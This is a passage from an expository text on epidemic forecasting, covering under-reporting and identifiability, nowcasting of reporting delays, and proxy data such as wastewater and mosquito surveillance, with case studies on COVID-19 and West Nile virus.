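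The fit also shows how an infection can be given a plausible date but a doubtful source. In simulations from the fitted model, background pressure from wild birds caused 27.8% of infections (95% interval 14.1% to 51.6%), and spread around infected premises caused the rest. Genetic studies of the virus in 2020–2022, however, found only a few cases where one premises had probably infected another. Davis and colleagues explain that their local term may be picking up wild birds that infect several neighbouring premises. This uncertainty might not matter for mapping next week's risk, but it would matter a lot for deciding whether to restrict lorries or keep ducks off ponds.

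The method can add a hidden infection only to a farm on its list, and until October 2024 keepers with fewer than 50 birds had no legal duty to register them. If a small unregistered flock caught the virus and passed it on, the analysis would attribute the resulting infections to a neighbouring farm or to wild birds.

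## Can case counts show how many infections went unreported?

The farm methods need a register, which in a human epidemic would have to list the whole population. Even then, most hidden infections would stay hidden, because people with a mild cough can recover at home without taking a test. Forecasters of human epidemics therefore usually work with daily case totals and describe the missing infections with one number, the reporting fraction, which case counts alone rarely determine.

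### How infections become reports

If $I_t$ people catch the infection on day $t$, the standard observation model for the number of reports $C_t$ is

$$
\mu_t=\rho\sum_{\tau\geq 1} I_{t-\tau}\,f_\tau,\qquad C_t\sim\mathrm{NegBin}(\mu_t,\kappa)
$$

where $\rho$ is the reporting fraction and $f_\tau$ is the probability that a report arrives $\tau$ days after the infection. Suppose half of all reports arrive after 7 days and half after 10. If 1,200 people caught the infection 7 days ago and 800 did so 10 days ago, the weighted average is 1,000, and a reporting fraction of 10% gives 100 expected reports today.

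The negative binomial distribution allows for observation noise. Its variance is $\mu_t+\mu_t^2/\kappa$, so with 100 expected reports and $\kappa=10$ the standard deviation is 33. A Poisson distribution gives 10, which is too small for most surveillance data because laboratories send results in batches and clinics close at weekends. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* uses the negative binomial version for Ireland, separately for each age group, and adds a factor for the day of the week. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) keeps the Poisson model for its estimates and inflates the variance afterwards.

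The delay from infection to report has two parts. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) combines the incubation period of COVID-19, which has a median of 5.1 days, with the time from first symptoms to a report, which varies by place. In Qatar, the median time from symptoms to report was 3 days. The distributions for Tokyo imply an average total delay of about 12 days, so today's count there mostly reflects infections from the week before last.

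### Different epidemics with the same case counts

Suppose surveillance reports 100 cases today. At 10% reporting they represent 1,000 infections, and at 20% they represent 500. We can't use the growth rate to tell which is right, because multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change its growth rate. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) derives this for the SIR model. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections and reports both grow at rate $\beta-\gamma$, whatever the reporting fraction.

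Chance variation does not help much either. If the day's infections follow a Poisson distribution and surveillance picks up each one independently, the reports are Poisson with mean 100 in both cases.

This is a failure of identifiability, meaning the data cannot separate one unknown from another, even in principle. In a closed population, the failure lasts only until susceptible people start to run out. One example is a hypothetical town of 100,000 people with $R_0=1.5$, an average infectious period of five days and no reporting delays.

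| | 10% reported | 20% reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People infected after 500 reports | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Growth rate at that point | 8.5% a day | 9.3% a day |
| People infected after 5,000 reports | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Reproduction number at that point | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Total reports by the end | 5,830 | 11,660 |

After 500 reports, the difference in growth rates changes the expected count a week later by about 5%. With the noise above, even a weekly total typically varies by around 13%, so the forecaster can't detect the difference. After 5,000 reports it is obvious. In one case, half the town has had the disease and the epidemic is nearly over, with about 830 reports to come. In the other, a quarter has had it and cases are still rising, with more than 6,600 reports to come.

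The 10% epidemic peaks at about 3,300 reports. Case counts show how many infections went unreported only around the time of the peak, but the forecaster most needs to know before then.

### Why the whole curve may not be enough

The table also makes two important assumptions, that all 100,000 people were susceptible at the start and that the transmission rate never changed.

Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, prove that constant under-reporting can stay hidden through an entire epidemic if nobody knows how many people were initially susceptible. Suppose that reporting in the town is 20% instead of 10%, but only half as many people, 50,000, were initially susceptible and the transmission rate was twice as high. The initial reproduction number is still 1.5. After 5,000 reports, 25,000 people have been infected,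 which is again half of those initially susceptible, and the daily reports match those of the epidemic with 10% reporting from beginning to end. *A linear noise approximation for stochastic epidemic models* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for stochastic models, where separating the detection probability from the size of the population at risk requires prior information.

Even perfect hospital records do not show how many infections went unreported. If 20 of today's infections will lead to a hospital admission, the risk of admission is 2% with 1,000 infections and 4% with 500, and both are believable for a new disease. The proof has two limits. The total infected cannot exceed the population, so if a town of 100,000 has 5,000 reports, at least 5% of infections were reported. The proof does not hold if many people catch the disease twice.

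A changing transmission rate causes the same difficulty. If people in the 20% epidemic take precautions that cut transmission by a third by the time of the 5,000th report, the reproduction number falls from 1.13 to 0.75. *Visual explanation of country specific differences in Covid-19 dynamics* (2020) compares an epidemic that stops because of immunity with one that stops because of control measures. When people relax, an epidemic stopped by control measures can return at once, while one stopped by immunity may return only slowly, so a forecaster who confuses the two will mispredict the next wave.

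Karami, Smirnova and colleagues have proposed a simple measure of how well data pin down a number like $\rho$. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) they define the practical identifiability index as

$$
\mathrm{PII}=\log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{upper end of the 95\% interval}}{\text{lower end}}\right)
$$

so an index of 1 means that the ends differ by a factor of ten. They call a parameter tightly constrained when the index is below 0.1, a ratio of about 1.26.

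One study fitted a deterministic SEIR model with a reporting fraction to daily influenza cases from San Francisco in 1918. With Poisson noise, the upper bound of the interval for the reporting fraction was 1.8 times the lower bound after 20 days of data, and 1.02 times after 63 days. With negative binomial noise, the intervals were generally wider, and the data constrained the fraction tightly only at day 63.

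I would not read much into the 2% figure because it depends on the model. The fit fixes the population at 550,000 and uses one transmission rate for all 63 days, so only immunity can end the wave. San Francisco reported about 28,000 cases, or 5% of its population. If $R_0$ was 1.5, ending the wave through immunity would have taken about 320,000 infections, which puts the reporting fraction near 9%. If people also helped end the wave by avoiding each other, far fewer infections would explain the same curve.

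The result at day 20 also looks too good, since early growth contains no information about $\rho$. That information probably came from other assumptions. Karami and colleagues fixed the number of people infected on day 0 in their simulations, which sets the scale of everything afterwards. They warn that the limits placed on each parameter can narrow the intervals too. Their simulations show that narrow intervals can miss the true value too often even when the model is correct. Of 104 tightly constrained results, 27 had 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

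### Measurements that settle the reporting fraction

A forecaster can estimate how many infections went unreported by comparing case counts with a separate measurement of total infections. Antibody surveys provide the most direct measurement because blood tests can detect past infections that nobody reported. *Significant relaxation of SARS-CoV-2-targeted non-pharmaceutical interventions may result in profound mortality* reports that roughly 10–20% of people in New York State had antibodies in spring 2020, while about 2% had tested positive by late April. These figures imply that 10–20% of infections were reported, so the estimate is still uncertain by a factor of two.

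Testing a random sample for current infection gives a similar answer during the epidemic, if the people chosen agree to take part. Mielke and Christiansen cite a Swedish survey in which about 17% took part and incidence was four times higher among women than men. They also point out that blood donors, a convenient group for antibody surveys, are not a random sample and do not cover all ages.

Death counts help estimate infections if the infection fatality ratio is known from another source. Five deaths a day imply 1,000 infections a day some weeks earlier if the ratio is 0.5%, but 500 if it is 1%, so a forecaster who doesn't know the ratio still has to choose between these estimates. Estimating the ratio for a new disease requires knowing the number of infections.

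Case counts can show how many measles infections went unreported in places without vaccination. Nearly every child there eventually catches measles, so over the years the number of infections roughly equals the number of births. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Surveillance Data* (2017) describes how modellers compare cumulative births with cumulative reported cases. If a city has 10,000 births a year and reports 4,000 cases a year, the reporting fraction is about 40%. The method relies on births replenishing the susceptible population at a known rate, so it doesn't apply to a new virus in its first months. Forecasters can also use wastewater measurements, which do not depend on who gets tested.

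### When the prior decides

If none of this is available, the likelihood is nearly flat in $\rho$, and the posterior is roughly the prior. In the town with 500 reports, a forecaster whose prior centres on 10% will expect about 5,800 reports in total, and one whose prior centres on 20% will expect about 11,700. Both may report narrow intervals, but the narrowness comes from their priors. Relying on the prior is reasonable if it is based on evidence, such as an antibody survey. Otherwise, the forecaster can repeat the forecast under several priors and show how much it changes.

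*Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models* (Mohammed, Karami and Chowell, 2025) fits a model with reported and unreported infections to Spain's first COVID-19 wave. Bayesian fitting did better on these data than least squares with resampling, though least squares did well on fully observed systems. The priors probably supplied some of the information missing from the case counts. But the models were scored on reported cases, and two models with very different reporting fractions can score equally well on those.

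The problem is harder when the reporting fraction changes over time. If infections stay level while expanded testing raises reporting from 10% to 20% over two weeks, reported cases grow by about 5% a day, as they would in a growing epidemic. Such shifts are common. Denmark, for example, did about one-thirtieth as many PCR tests in autumn 2022 as a year before. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026), a study of New York City, does not explicitly model the link between infections and confirmed cases, and notes that doing so would help separate changes in transmission from changes in reporting. The study also shows how a prior can produce a finding. When the analysis forced parameters for successive waves into a fixed order, the posterior was ordered too, partly because the prior required it. The ordering also reduced the errors in one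 of the models, but a better fit does not prove that the prior was right.

### Unreported infections in China, January 2020

The best-known attempt to estimate the unreported fraction during an outbreak is *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2020), which covered the first weeks of COVID-19. It modelled 375 Chinese cities linked by travel, using phone location data from the 2018 Spring Festival to estimate travel in 2020. The model divided people in each city into susceptible, exposed, documented infectious and undocumented infectious groups, with a separate transmission rate for each infectious group. Li, Pei and colleagues fitted it with an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many simulated epidemics in parallel and adjusts them towards each day's reported cases.

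Surveillance documented an estimated 14% of infections between 10 and 23 January (95% interval 10–18%), before the travel restrictions. Undocumented infections were about 55% as contagious as documented ones, but were so numerous that they caused 86% of all infections. After 23 January, the estimated share documented rose to 65%.

Li, Pei and colleagues argue that the many cities and the travel between them make the unreported fraction identifiable. This is plausible because infections among travellers indicate the size of the outbreak they came from. If one in 1,000 people in Wuhan travels to another city each day, and one infected traveller a day arrives in that city, Wuhan has about 1,000 infected people well enough to travel. The method recovered the correct parameters in tests on simulated outbreaks, but the same model generated those outbreaks, so the tests could not reveal errors in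 the model itself.

*Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for networks of biological populations* (Li, Ionides and colleagues, 2023) found several problems with the original model. Ten cities had no incoming travellers in the data, so their cases were impossible under the model. With that fixed, the model still fitted the reported cases far worse than a formula that treats each city's daily counts as independent draws from one distribution. Letting the transmission rate vary at random improved the fit greatly. The paper's preferred version estimates that 8% (7–8%) of infections were reported before the restrictions and 48% after. A less constrained version estimates 11% and 38%, but it also has people staying infectious for 35 days before the restrictions, which is not believable.

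The intervals of 10–18% and 7–8% don't overlap, so at least one is too narrow. The multiplier that scales the travel data, which were supposed to provide a measure of infections, also roughly doubled, from 1.36 to 2.87. Both analyses still indicate that surveillance missed the great majority of early infections.

Antibody surveys in Wuhan provide a check that doesn't depend on either model. Han, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Seroprevalence in Wuhan, China*, tested 35,326 residents in April and May 2020, when the city had 50,340 confirmed cases. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Seroprevalence and asymptomatic carrier status of SARS-CoV-2 in Wuhan City*, tested healthy people that spring. *The prevalence of antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 among blood donors in China* covers donors, and *Occurrence of COVID-19 Symptoms During SARS-CoV-2 Infection Defines Waning of Humoral Immunity*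 covers hospital outpatients and gives the city's population as more than 11.2 million. *Seroprevalence and humoral immune durability of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in Wuhan, China*, from the English health service's Specialist Pharmacy Service, summarises a study of 9,542 people. Multiplying the percentage with antibodies in each study by 11.2 million gives the following rough figures.

| People tested in Wuhan | With antibodies | Implied infections | Share confirmed |
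| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy people | 1.68% | 188,000 | 27% |
| Blood donors | 2.66% | 298,000 | 17% |
| Residents of four communities | 3.77% | 422,000 | 12% |
| Hospital outpatients | 3.93% | 440,000 | 11% |
| Study summarised by SPS | 6.92% | 775,000 | 6% |

False positives are unlikely to explain these results. The donor study used the same procedure and found antibodies in only 0.033% of donors in Shenzhen. The surveys differ mostly because they tested different groups at different times. Han and colleagues also excluded anyone who had already tested positive, so adding the confirmed cases back lowers their share to about 11%.

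The early estimate of 14% falls within the range, but the later estimate of 65% is hard to reconcile with it. Li, Pei and colleagues estimated about 13,000 infections in Wuhan from 10 to 23 January. If surveillance caught 14% of those and 65% of all later ones, 50,340 confirmed cases would imply fewer than 90,000 infections, or 0.8% of the city. Even the lowest survey figure is twice that. One explanation is that their model uses a single fraction for the whole country, while Wuhan's hospitals may have missed far more infections than hospitals elsewhere. Li, Pei and colleagues advised caution about the later figure because testing and care-seeking were changing so fast.

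### Nowcasting the latest days

Counts for the most recent days also miss cases that will be reported later. Suppose 100 people fall ill every day, and clinics report 20% of them the same day, 50% by the next day, 80% by the second day and all of them by the third. A table of cases by date of illness then shows 100 for each day up to three days ago, 80 for two days ago, 50 for yesterday and 20 for today, so a steady epidemic appears to be declining sharply.

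Correcting for reporting delays is called nowcasting. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) distinguishes it from forecasting because the events have already happened and only the reports are late. The simplest correction divides each day's count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by then, so today's count of 20 becomes $20/0.2=100$. Today's estimate is the least certain, with a typical error of about 20 cases, compared with 5 for the day before yesterday. A Bayesian nowcast treats each day's eventual count as a latent variable and carries this uncertainty into the forecast.

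The delays can be much longer than three days. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which teams use genetic sequences to estimate each coronavirus variant's share. Laboratories often submit sequences weeks after collecting the sample, so each week the teams predict the shares for 42 days, from 31 days in the past to 10 days ahead.

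Nowcasting assumes that reports arrive about as quickly as they did before. If 100 of today's cases will eventually be reported, but a backlog cuts same-day reporting from 20% to 10%, ten reports arrive today, the correction scales them up to 50, and the epidemic seems to have halved overnight. Nowcasting also estimates only the cases that will eventually be reported. Even with the correct reporting delay, it would give 100 in this example whether there were 1,000 infections or 500.

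Infections are harder to nowcast than reports because the delay is longer. When infections take an average of 12 days to be reported, as in Tokyo, case counts contain little information about the past week's infections, so the estimate for those days comes mostly from the transmission model. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) cites evidence that such delays bias real-time estimates and make forecasts worse near turning points. Suppose infections grew by 5% a day until a lockdown 12 days ago and have fallen by 5% a day since. Today's reports still mostly reflect the growth. A forecaster who extends that growth to the present will start the forecast with about 3.3 times the true number of new infections a day.

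## How can indirect data stand in for a missing input?

Case reports are rarely the only data available during an outbreak. Mosquito control staff trap insects and test them for viruses, and treatment plants can sample sewage that contains virus from people who never saw a doctor. For the New Zealand cattle epidemic, Jewell and Brown used blood samples from cattle to learn where the ticks lived. These are proxy observations, measurements of something related to the missing input. Modelers usually include them by adding a second likelihood to the model.

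Let $v$ be the missing driver of transmission, $y$ the case data and $z$ the proxy data. The forecaster gives $v$ a prior, writes down how probable the proxy data would be for each value of $v$, and multiplies this by the likelihood of the epidemic:

$$
p(v,\theta,\phi\mid y,z)\;\propto\;p(v)\,p(\theta)\,p(\phi)\;\times\;p(y\mid v,\theta)\;\times\;p(z\mid v,\phi)
$$

The transmission parameters are $\theta$, and $\phi$ describes the link between the unmeasured driver and the proxy. The forecaster infers $\theta$, $\phi$ and the driver together.

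Suppose a region has had no cases of an insect-borne disease, and the forecaster initially thinks the insect is equally likely to be common or rare there. If it is common, the chance of seeing no cases so far is 50%, because the infection may not have arrived yet. If it is rare, the chance is nearly 100%. The case data alone cut the probability that the insect is common to one third. Then 3 out of 10 traps catch it. If each trap has a 40% chance of catching the insect where it is common and a 5% chance where it is rare, this result is about 20 times as likely if the insect is common. The odds that it is common rise from 1 to 2 to about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. The forecast should now treat the region as vulnerable even though it has no cases.

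The 40% and 5% are part of $\phi$, and in practice nobody knows them exactly. Joint inference can estimate them from other regions. Where the disease has spread widely, the insect must be common, so the share of successful traps there is an estimate of the 40%.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the two kinds of data are independent once $v$ and the parameters are known, so that an error in one is unrelated to an error in the other. This can easily be false. News of a death from a mosquito-borne virus may lead doctors to test more patients and the mosquito control district to set traps near the victim's home. Both series then rise because of the same news story, but the model treats the increases as separate pieces of evidence. The resulting forecast is too high and too confident.

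### When the proxy and the case counts disagree

Suppose wastewater measurements suggest that infections are multiplying by 1.2 a week, with a standard error of 0.05, while case counts suggest 0.9 with the same standard error. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives an estimate of 1.05 with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.12. This interval is narrower than either source gives alone, and it excludes both original estimates. It does not widen when the sources conflict, because the formula treats both standard errors as correct. Fitting each source separately first would show that the estimates are more than four standard errors apart, so at least one of them is almost certainly biased.

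A richer joint model could explain the gap by a fall in the reporting fraction, provided the forecaster has allowed for one. The alternative is to estimate the driver from the proxy first and not let the case data revise it. Statisticians call this a cut model, or modular inference. Somerset, Slater and Brown (2025), in *Wastewater-based reproduction rates for epidemic curve reconstruction*, use it for COVID-19. They fit a smooth trend to the virus concentrations at several treatment plants, without using any case data, and draw 500 possible trends from the posterior. For each one they then fit a model of infections $I_j$ and reported cases $Y_j$ in week $j$:

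$$
R_j=\frac{\tilde\mu_j}{\tilde\mu_{j-1}},\qquad I_j\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(R_j\,I_{j-1}),\qquad Y_j\sim\mathrm{Bin}(I_j,\pi_j)
$$

where $\tilde\mu_j$ is the week's virus level and $\pi_j$ is the reporting fraction, which follows a random walk. Repeating the second step for all 500 trends carries the uncertainty about the wastewater into the final result. Plugging in a single best trend would lose it.

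In the example above, this method keeps the growth factor at 1.2. Since infections rose by 20% while reports fell by 10%, the estimated reporting fraction falls by a quarter, say from 20% to 15%. Like the growth rate of case counts, the ratios $R_j$ do not determine the total number of infections, so Somerset and colleagues checked their total for Toronto against estimates from antibody surveys.

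They justify the cut by arguing that changes in testing rules, data-entry errors and differences between people who do and don't get tested all distort case counts. Their model does not represent these distortions in detail, so in a joint fit they could skew the transmission estimate. Wastewater also covers a more representative group of people than testing does.

Cutting prevents case data from correcting a mistake in the first stage. If a new variant makes each infected person shed 20% more virus, the method wrongly infers both growth in infections and a fall in reporting. When both likelihoods are right, the joint posterior is correct and uses all the information. But Somerset and colleagues criticise an earlier joint model of New Zealand's COVID-19 data for fixing in advance the number that relates wastewater to infections, even though the results were sensitive to that number. Cutting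 therefore makes most sense for a forecaster who trusts the proxy model and doubts the model of case reporting.

### Three ways to use a proxy

A proxy can enter the model as a covariate, a measured quantity that scales the transmission rate. Temperature is a common choice for mosquito-borne diseases. A mosquito that bites an infected bird can't pass on the virus until it has multiplied inside the mosquito, and this takes less time in warm weather. DeFelice, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Use of temperature to improve West Nile virus forecasts*, multiply the contact rate between mosquitoes and birds by

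$$
\kappa(T)=-0.132+C\,T
$$

where $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and set $\kappa$ to zero when the formula gives a negative value. If $C$ were 0.01, transmission would stop below 13.2°C, and warming from 20°C to 25°C would multiply it by 1.7. A covariate needs no second likelihood, because the forecaster takes its values as known and estimates only the strength of its effect, here $C$. But a forecast for next month then needs next month's temperatures.

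Infection rates in trapped mosquitoes are observations of a hidden state, the proportion of mosquitoes carrying the virus, so they need a second likelihood. Laboratories test mosquitoes in pools, and a pool is negative only if every mosquito in it is uninfected. *Modeling and Surveillance of Reporting Delays of Mosquitoes and Humans* (DeFelice, Birger and colleagues, 2019) uses data from four sites, where staff sent in 212,179 mosquitoes in 7,064 pools, about 30 to a pool, and 500 pools tested positive. If $p$ is the infected proportion, then $(1-p)^{30}\approx 0.93$, the share of pools that tested negative, so $p$ is about 2.4 per 1,000. At that level, a sample of 300 mosquitoes has almost an even chance of containing no infected ones, which helps explain why the 2018 study ignored weeks with smaller samples.

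Wastewater offers a second noisy measure of the infections themselves. In a simple version, the expected concentration on day $t$ is

$$
E[G_t]=\psi\sum_{\tau\geq 0} I_{t-\tau}\,s_\tau
$$

where $s_\tau$ describes how much virus a person sheds $\tau$ days after infection and $\psi$ converts infections into a concentration. This has the same form as the equation for reported cases, with $\psi$ in place of the reporting fraction, so wastewater shows growth or decline but doesn't settle the number of infections by itself.

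*Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater* describes EpiSewer, a Bayesian model that estimates $R_t$ from raw wastewater measurements by modeling infection dynamics, shedding and measurement noise together. Researchers ran it for three seasons at 6 to 14 Swiss treatment plants. It gave consistent estimates for influenza A, respiratory syncytial virus and the COVID-19 virus, although concentrations of the first two viruses were 10 to 50 times lower. Its two-week forecasts of concentrations were well calibrated, but that does not show how well it would forecast illness.

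### West Nile virus in twelve US counties

West Nile virus circulates between mosquitoes and birds. Mosquitoes also infect people, but people do not pass the virus back. Hence a forecaster who has only human case reports sees a side effect of the epidemic. DeFelice and colleagues modelled the cycle in birds and mosquitoes and added human cases at the end:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{new mosquito infections per day} &= \kappa(T)\,\beta(t)\,S_M\,\frac{I_B}{N_B}+\alpha S_M\\
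\text{new bird infections per day} &= \kappa(T)\,\beta(t)\,I_M\,\frac{S_B}{N_B}\\
\text{human cases per day} &\sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\eta\,I_M)
\end{aligned}
$$

The subscripts $M$ and $B$ stand for mosquitoes and birds. The contact rate $\beta(t)$ changes during the season because mosquitoes switch from biting birds to biting mammals. The term $\alpha$ accounts for virus introduced from outside during the first 50 days. The factor $\eta$ combines how often mosquitoes bite people, how often a bite causes infection, and how often an infection is recorded. Only about 4% of human infections are recorded, and the forecasts depend on this share staying roughly constant.

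For each season, 300 simulations started four weeks before the first positive mosquito sample. Every week, an ensemble Kalman filter adjusted them towards the latest mosquito infection rates and human case counts, and they then ran to the end of the season. If the traps contain more infected mosquitoes than the simulations predicted, the filter raises $I_M$, and the expected number of human cases rises before doctors have reported any.

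The system was tested on 110 past outbreak seasons in 12 counties, with and without temperature data. A forecast of human cases counted as accurate if the average of the simulations was within 25% or one case of the true number, whichever was larger. This standard is lenient for a county with only two or three cases, and it does not test the forecast's stated uncertainty.

| Forecast | Without temperature | With temperature |
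| --- | --- | --- |
| Human cases, one week ahead | 73% | 74% |
| Human cases, two weeks ahead | 60% | 63% |
| Human cases, three weeks ahead | 52% | 57% |
| Human cases, four weeks ahead | 48% | 52% |
| Season's human cases, made in the predicted peak week | 32% | 63% |
| Season's human cases, made one week later | 35% | 70% |
| Season's human cases, made two weeks later | 49% | 73% |

The first four rows cover late July to early October, when 70% of human cases occur. The predicted peak in the last three rows is the peak of infection among mosquitoes. Only a quarter of human cases come before it, so doubling the accuracy at that point is useful. Earlier in the season, however, the simpler model without temperature gave better forecasts of the number of human cases and the height of the mosquito peak.

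DeFelice and colleagues also compared several versions of the temperature data. Each day's average over 1981–2000 gave the best forecasts, better than the temperatures recorded that year. A single seasonal average, or the same temperatures in shuffled order, did worse than no temperature data. So including the usual seasonal rise and fall in temperature improved the forecasts, but including that year's departures from it did not improve them further. This is convenient for real-time forecasting because the historical average is always available. It also means that information about that year's mosquito conditions had to come from the mosquito samples rather than the temperature data.

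They also tried to include mosquito abundance, which sounds like the obvious missing input. Accuracy was slightly lower for most outcomes.

### What reporting delays did to the forecasts

The tests on past seasons counted each human case in the week the person fell ill. During the 2017 season, DeFelice and colleagues ran the system in real time in Chicago, Coachella Valley in California, Suffolk County in New York and St Tammany Parish in Louisiana. The mosquito forecasts were about as good as the earlier tests had suggested. The forecasts of human cases showed little skill, and a week or two before the mosquito peak they began to underestimate the season's total.

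Confirmed cases at these sites became public an average of 5.5 weeks after the person fell ill, and the longest delay was 14 weeks. Only 37 people fell ill, so the human results rest on little data. To measure the effect of delay more reliably, the researchers reran the 110 past seasons with artificial delays and looked at the period from two weeks before the mosquito peak to three weeks after it.

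| Delay in human case reports | Loss of accuracy without temperature | Loss of accuracy with temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 weeks on average (notification only) | 2% | 10% |
| 5.5 weeks on average (notification and confirmation) | 14% | 26% |

The delay probably worsens the forecast through $\eta$. Infected mosquitoes are multiplying but recent human cases are missing, so the filter infers that mosquitoes rarely infect people and lowers its forecast. This is the nowcasting problem again, and the system did not correct for it. The delay hurt the model with temperature more, so slow reporting also cancels some of the benefit of adding temperature.

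A one-week delay in the mosquito results hardly affected the forecasts of human cases and reduced accuracy by about 5% for mosquito outcomes. Districts can shorten that delay by testing on site, but this is expensive. St Tammany Parish would pay \$15 a test instead of the \$1.50 that the state laboratory charges.

### Colorado, 2023

Colorado reported 631 West Nile cases in 2023, more than any other US state. In *A real-time forecasting and estimating system of West Nile virus*, Yi, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio (2024) forecast that outbreak one to three weeks ahead without mosquito samples. Their filter received only human case reports, and weather was the only outside information about mosquitoes. In the model, mosquito births rise with rainfall and with temperature above 16°C, while the daily death rate falls from 6.7% at 16°C to 2% at 30°C.

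Including the weather reduced the typical error in the running total of cases by between 10% and 15%, compared with a version that ignored it. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the range of new cases that occurred, improved more. It rose from $-3.2$ to $-1.8$ one week ahead, from $-3.8$ to $-1.8$ two weeks ahead and from $-3.9$ to $-2.2$ three weeks ahead. On average, the forecasts with weather gave four to seven times as much probability to the correct range.

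The comparison may overstate the value of the weather data. In the version without weather, mosquitoes bred and died at constant rates from June to December, even in autumn. A version that used typical seasonal weather for Colorado might have done nearly as well, given what DeFelice and colleagues found with average temperatures. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that one state and one season are a narrow test.

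Their system estimated 2,518 infections without symptoms alongside 621 reported cases by 8 October. That makes 80% of infections symptomless, which is the centre of the prior they chose for that share, so the case data added almost nothing to the estimate. If only 4% of infections are recorded, as DeFelice and colleagues assume, 621 cases would imply about 15,500 infections, roughly five times the system's total.

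### Do wastewater data improve forecasts?

Wastewater data should give early warning of hospital admissions. According to *Flush with Data*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, people shed the most coronavirus around the time symptoms begin, and admission often follows one to two weeks later. Hospital figures can then take another week or more to arrive, whereas wastewater results are often ready within a week of sampling. The practical test is whether forecasts that include wastewater data are better than forecasts based on past admissions alone.

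Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, found that wastewater data did not significantly improve forecasts. They used 82 weeks of data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. Virus levels in wastewater correlated with national hospitalisation rates at up to 0.86 and led them by up to eight days. Yet the best seven-day forecast came from an autoregression without wastewater, with an average error of 4.76%. The target was a seven-day average, which changes slowly, so its recent values already predicted it well and wastewater could add little.

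In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) did find that wastewater data improved forecasts of weekly COVID-19 admissions in Virginia from October 2021 to December 2023. They used samples from 36 treatment plants. Their model predicts each week's admissions from the previous two weeks of admissions and virus levels, and they refitted it every week to a short stretch of recent data. Including wastewater raised coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, by 20 percentage points, and helped most in critical phases such as surges. Wastewater remained useful when they simulated reporting delays. Some of the gain may come from the change of model, because the baseline was a different kind of autoregression.

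Gorin, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective Forecasting of COVID-19 Hospitalizations in New York State*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison. They ran an SEIR model of New York's counties, linked by commuting, with and without wastewater data for 2023–2024. Statewide forecasts were better with wastewater data at every horizon from one to eight weeks. Forecasts from admissions alone often overestimated admissions and predicted surges that did not happen. County-level results were mixed. The researchers call their findings preliminary and do not give the size of the gain.

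These results are compatible if wastewater helps mainly when the trend is changing. In a steady period, last week's admissions already contain nearly everything a one-week forecast needs. But the studies used different models, places and forecast horizons, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### How proxies fail

Google Flu Trends is the standard warning about indirect data. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, using the frequency of searches that had matched official figures in the past. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates reached about twice the official figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Extrapolating from official figures that were weeks old gave smaller errors, and combining them with Google's estimates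 reduced the errors further. People search for flu when it is in the news as well as when they are ill, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that affected what people typed.

The link between a proxy and its target can also change for biological reasons. Radermacher and colleagues mention new variants and growing immunity, either of which can change how much virus an infected person sheds or how likely that person is to need a hospital. If immunity halves the risk of admission, a model that still uses last year's link will predict twice as many admissions as occur. Adiga and colleagues tested the link between wastewater and admissions in Virginia over short windows. Wastewater often helped to predict admissions during surges, but at other times the link weakened or even reversed.

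Forecasters can let the link between the proxy and the missing input vary over time, as Gorin and colleagues do by re-estimating it with each new observation. This protects against drift but makes the proxy less informative. Suppose the virus level in sewage doubles while reported cases stay flat. Infections may have doubled while the reporting fraction halved, or infections may be flat while each person sheds twice as much. If the model lets both the reporting fraction and the shedding vary freely, the forecaster cannot use these data to tell which explanation is right. The forecaster has to assume that one changes more slowly than the other, or find a third source such as an antibody survey.

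Sometimes the proxy measures something slightly different from what the model needs. The mosquito tests detect virus in insects that can't yet transmit it because the virus hasn't reached their salivary glands. Adiga and colleagues point out that the virus concentration in wastewater mostly reflects how many people are currently infected, while admissions count new events. After a peak, people infected weeks ago are still shedding virus, so the concentration can stay high while new infections fall.

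Weather is a poor guide to mosquito populations in places where mosquitoes behave in new ways. Bartlow, Manore and colleagues report in *Forecasting Zoonotic Infectious Disease Response to Climate Change* (2019) that mosquitoes often don't match climate-based predictions. The Asian tiger mosquito, for example, has settled in conditions unlike those of its original range. Drought can increase mosquito numbers by leaving stagnant pools in streams. In southeast Australia, people responded to drought by installing water tanks, which may help another species spread. The Colorado model's rule that more rain always means more mosquitoes would be wrong in such places.

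Averaging over a large area can also hide an outbreak. Adiga and colleagues summarise each Virginia region by the median of its sewer catchments. If five catchments each have a level of 10 and one jumps to 40, the median stays at 10 and the mean rises only to 16. Averages are also harder to compare over time when the set of measured places changes. In the German data, the number of participating plants ranged from 28 to 133, so the national average did not always describe the same population.

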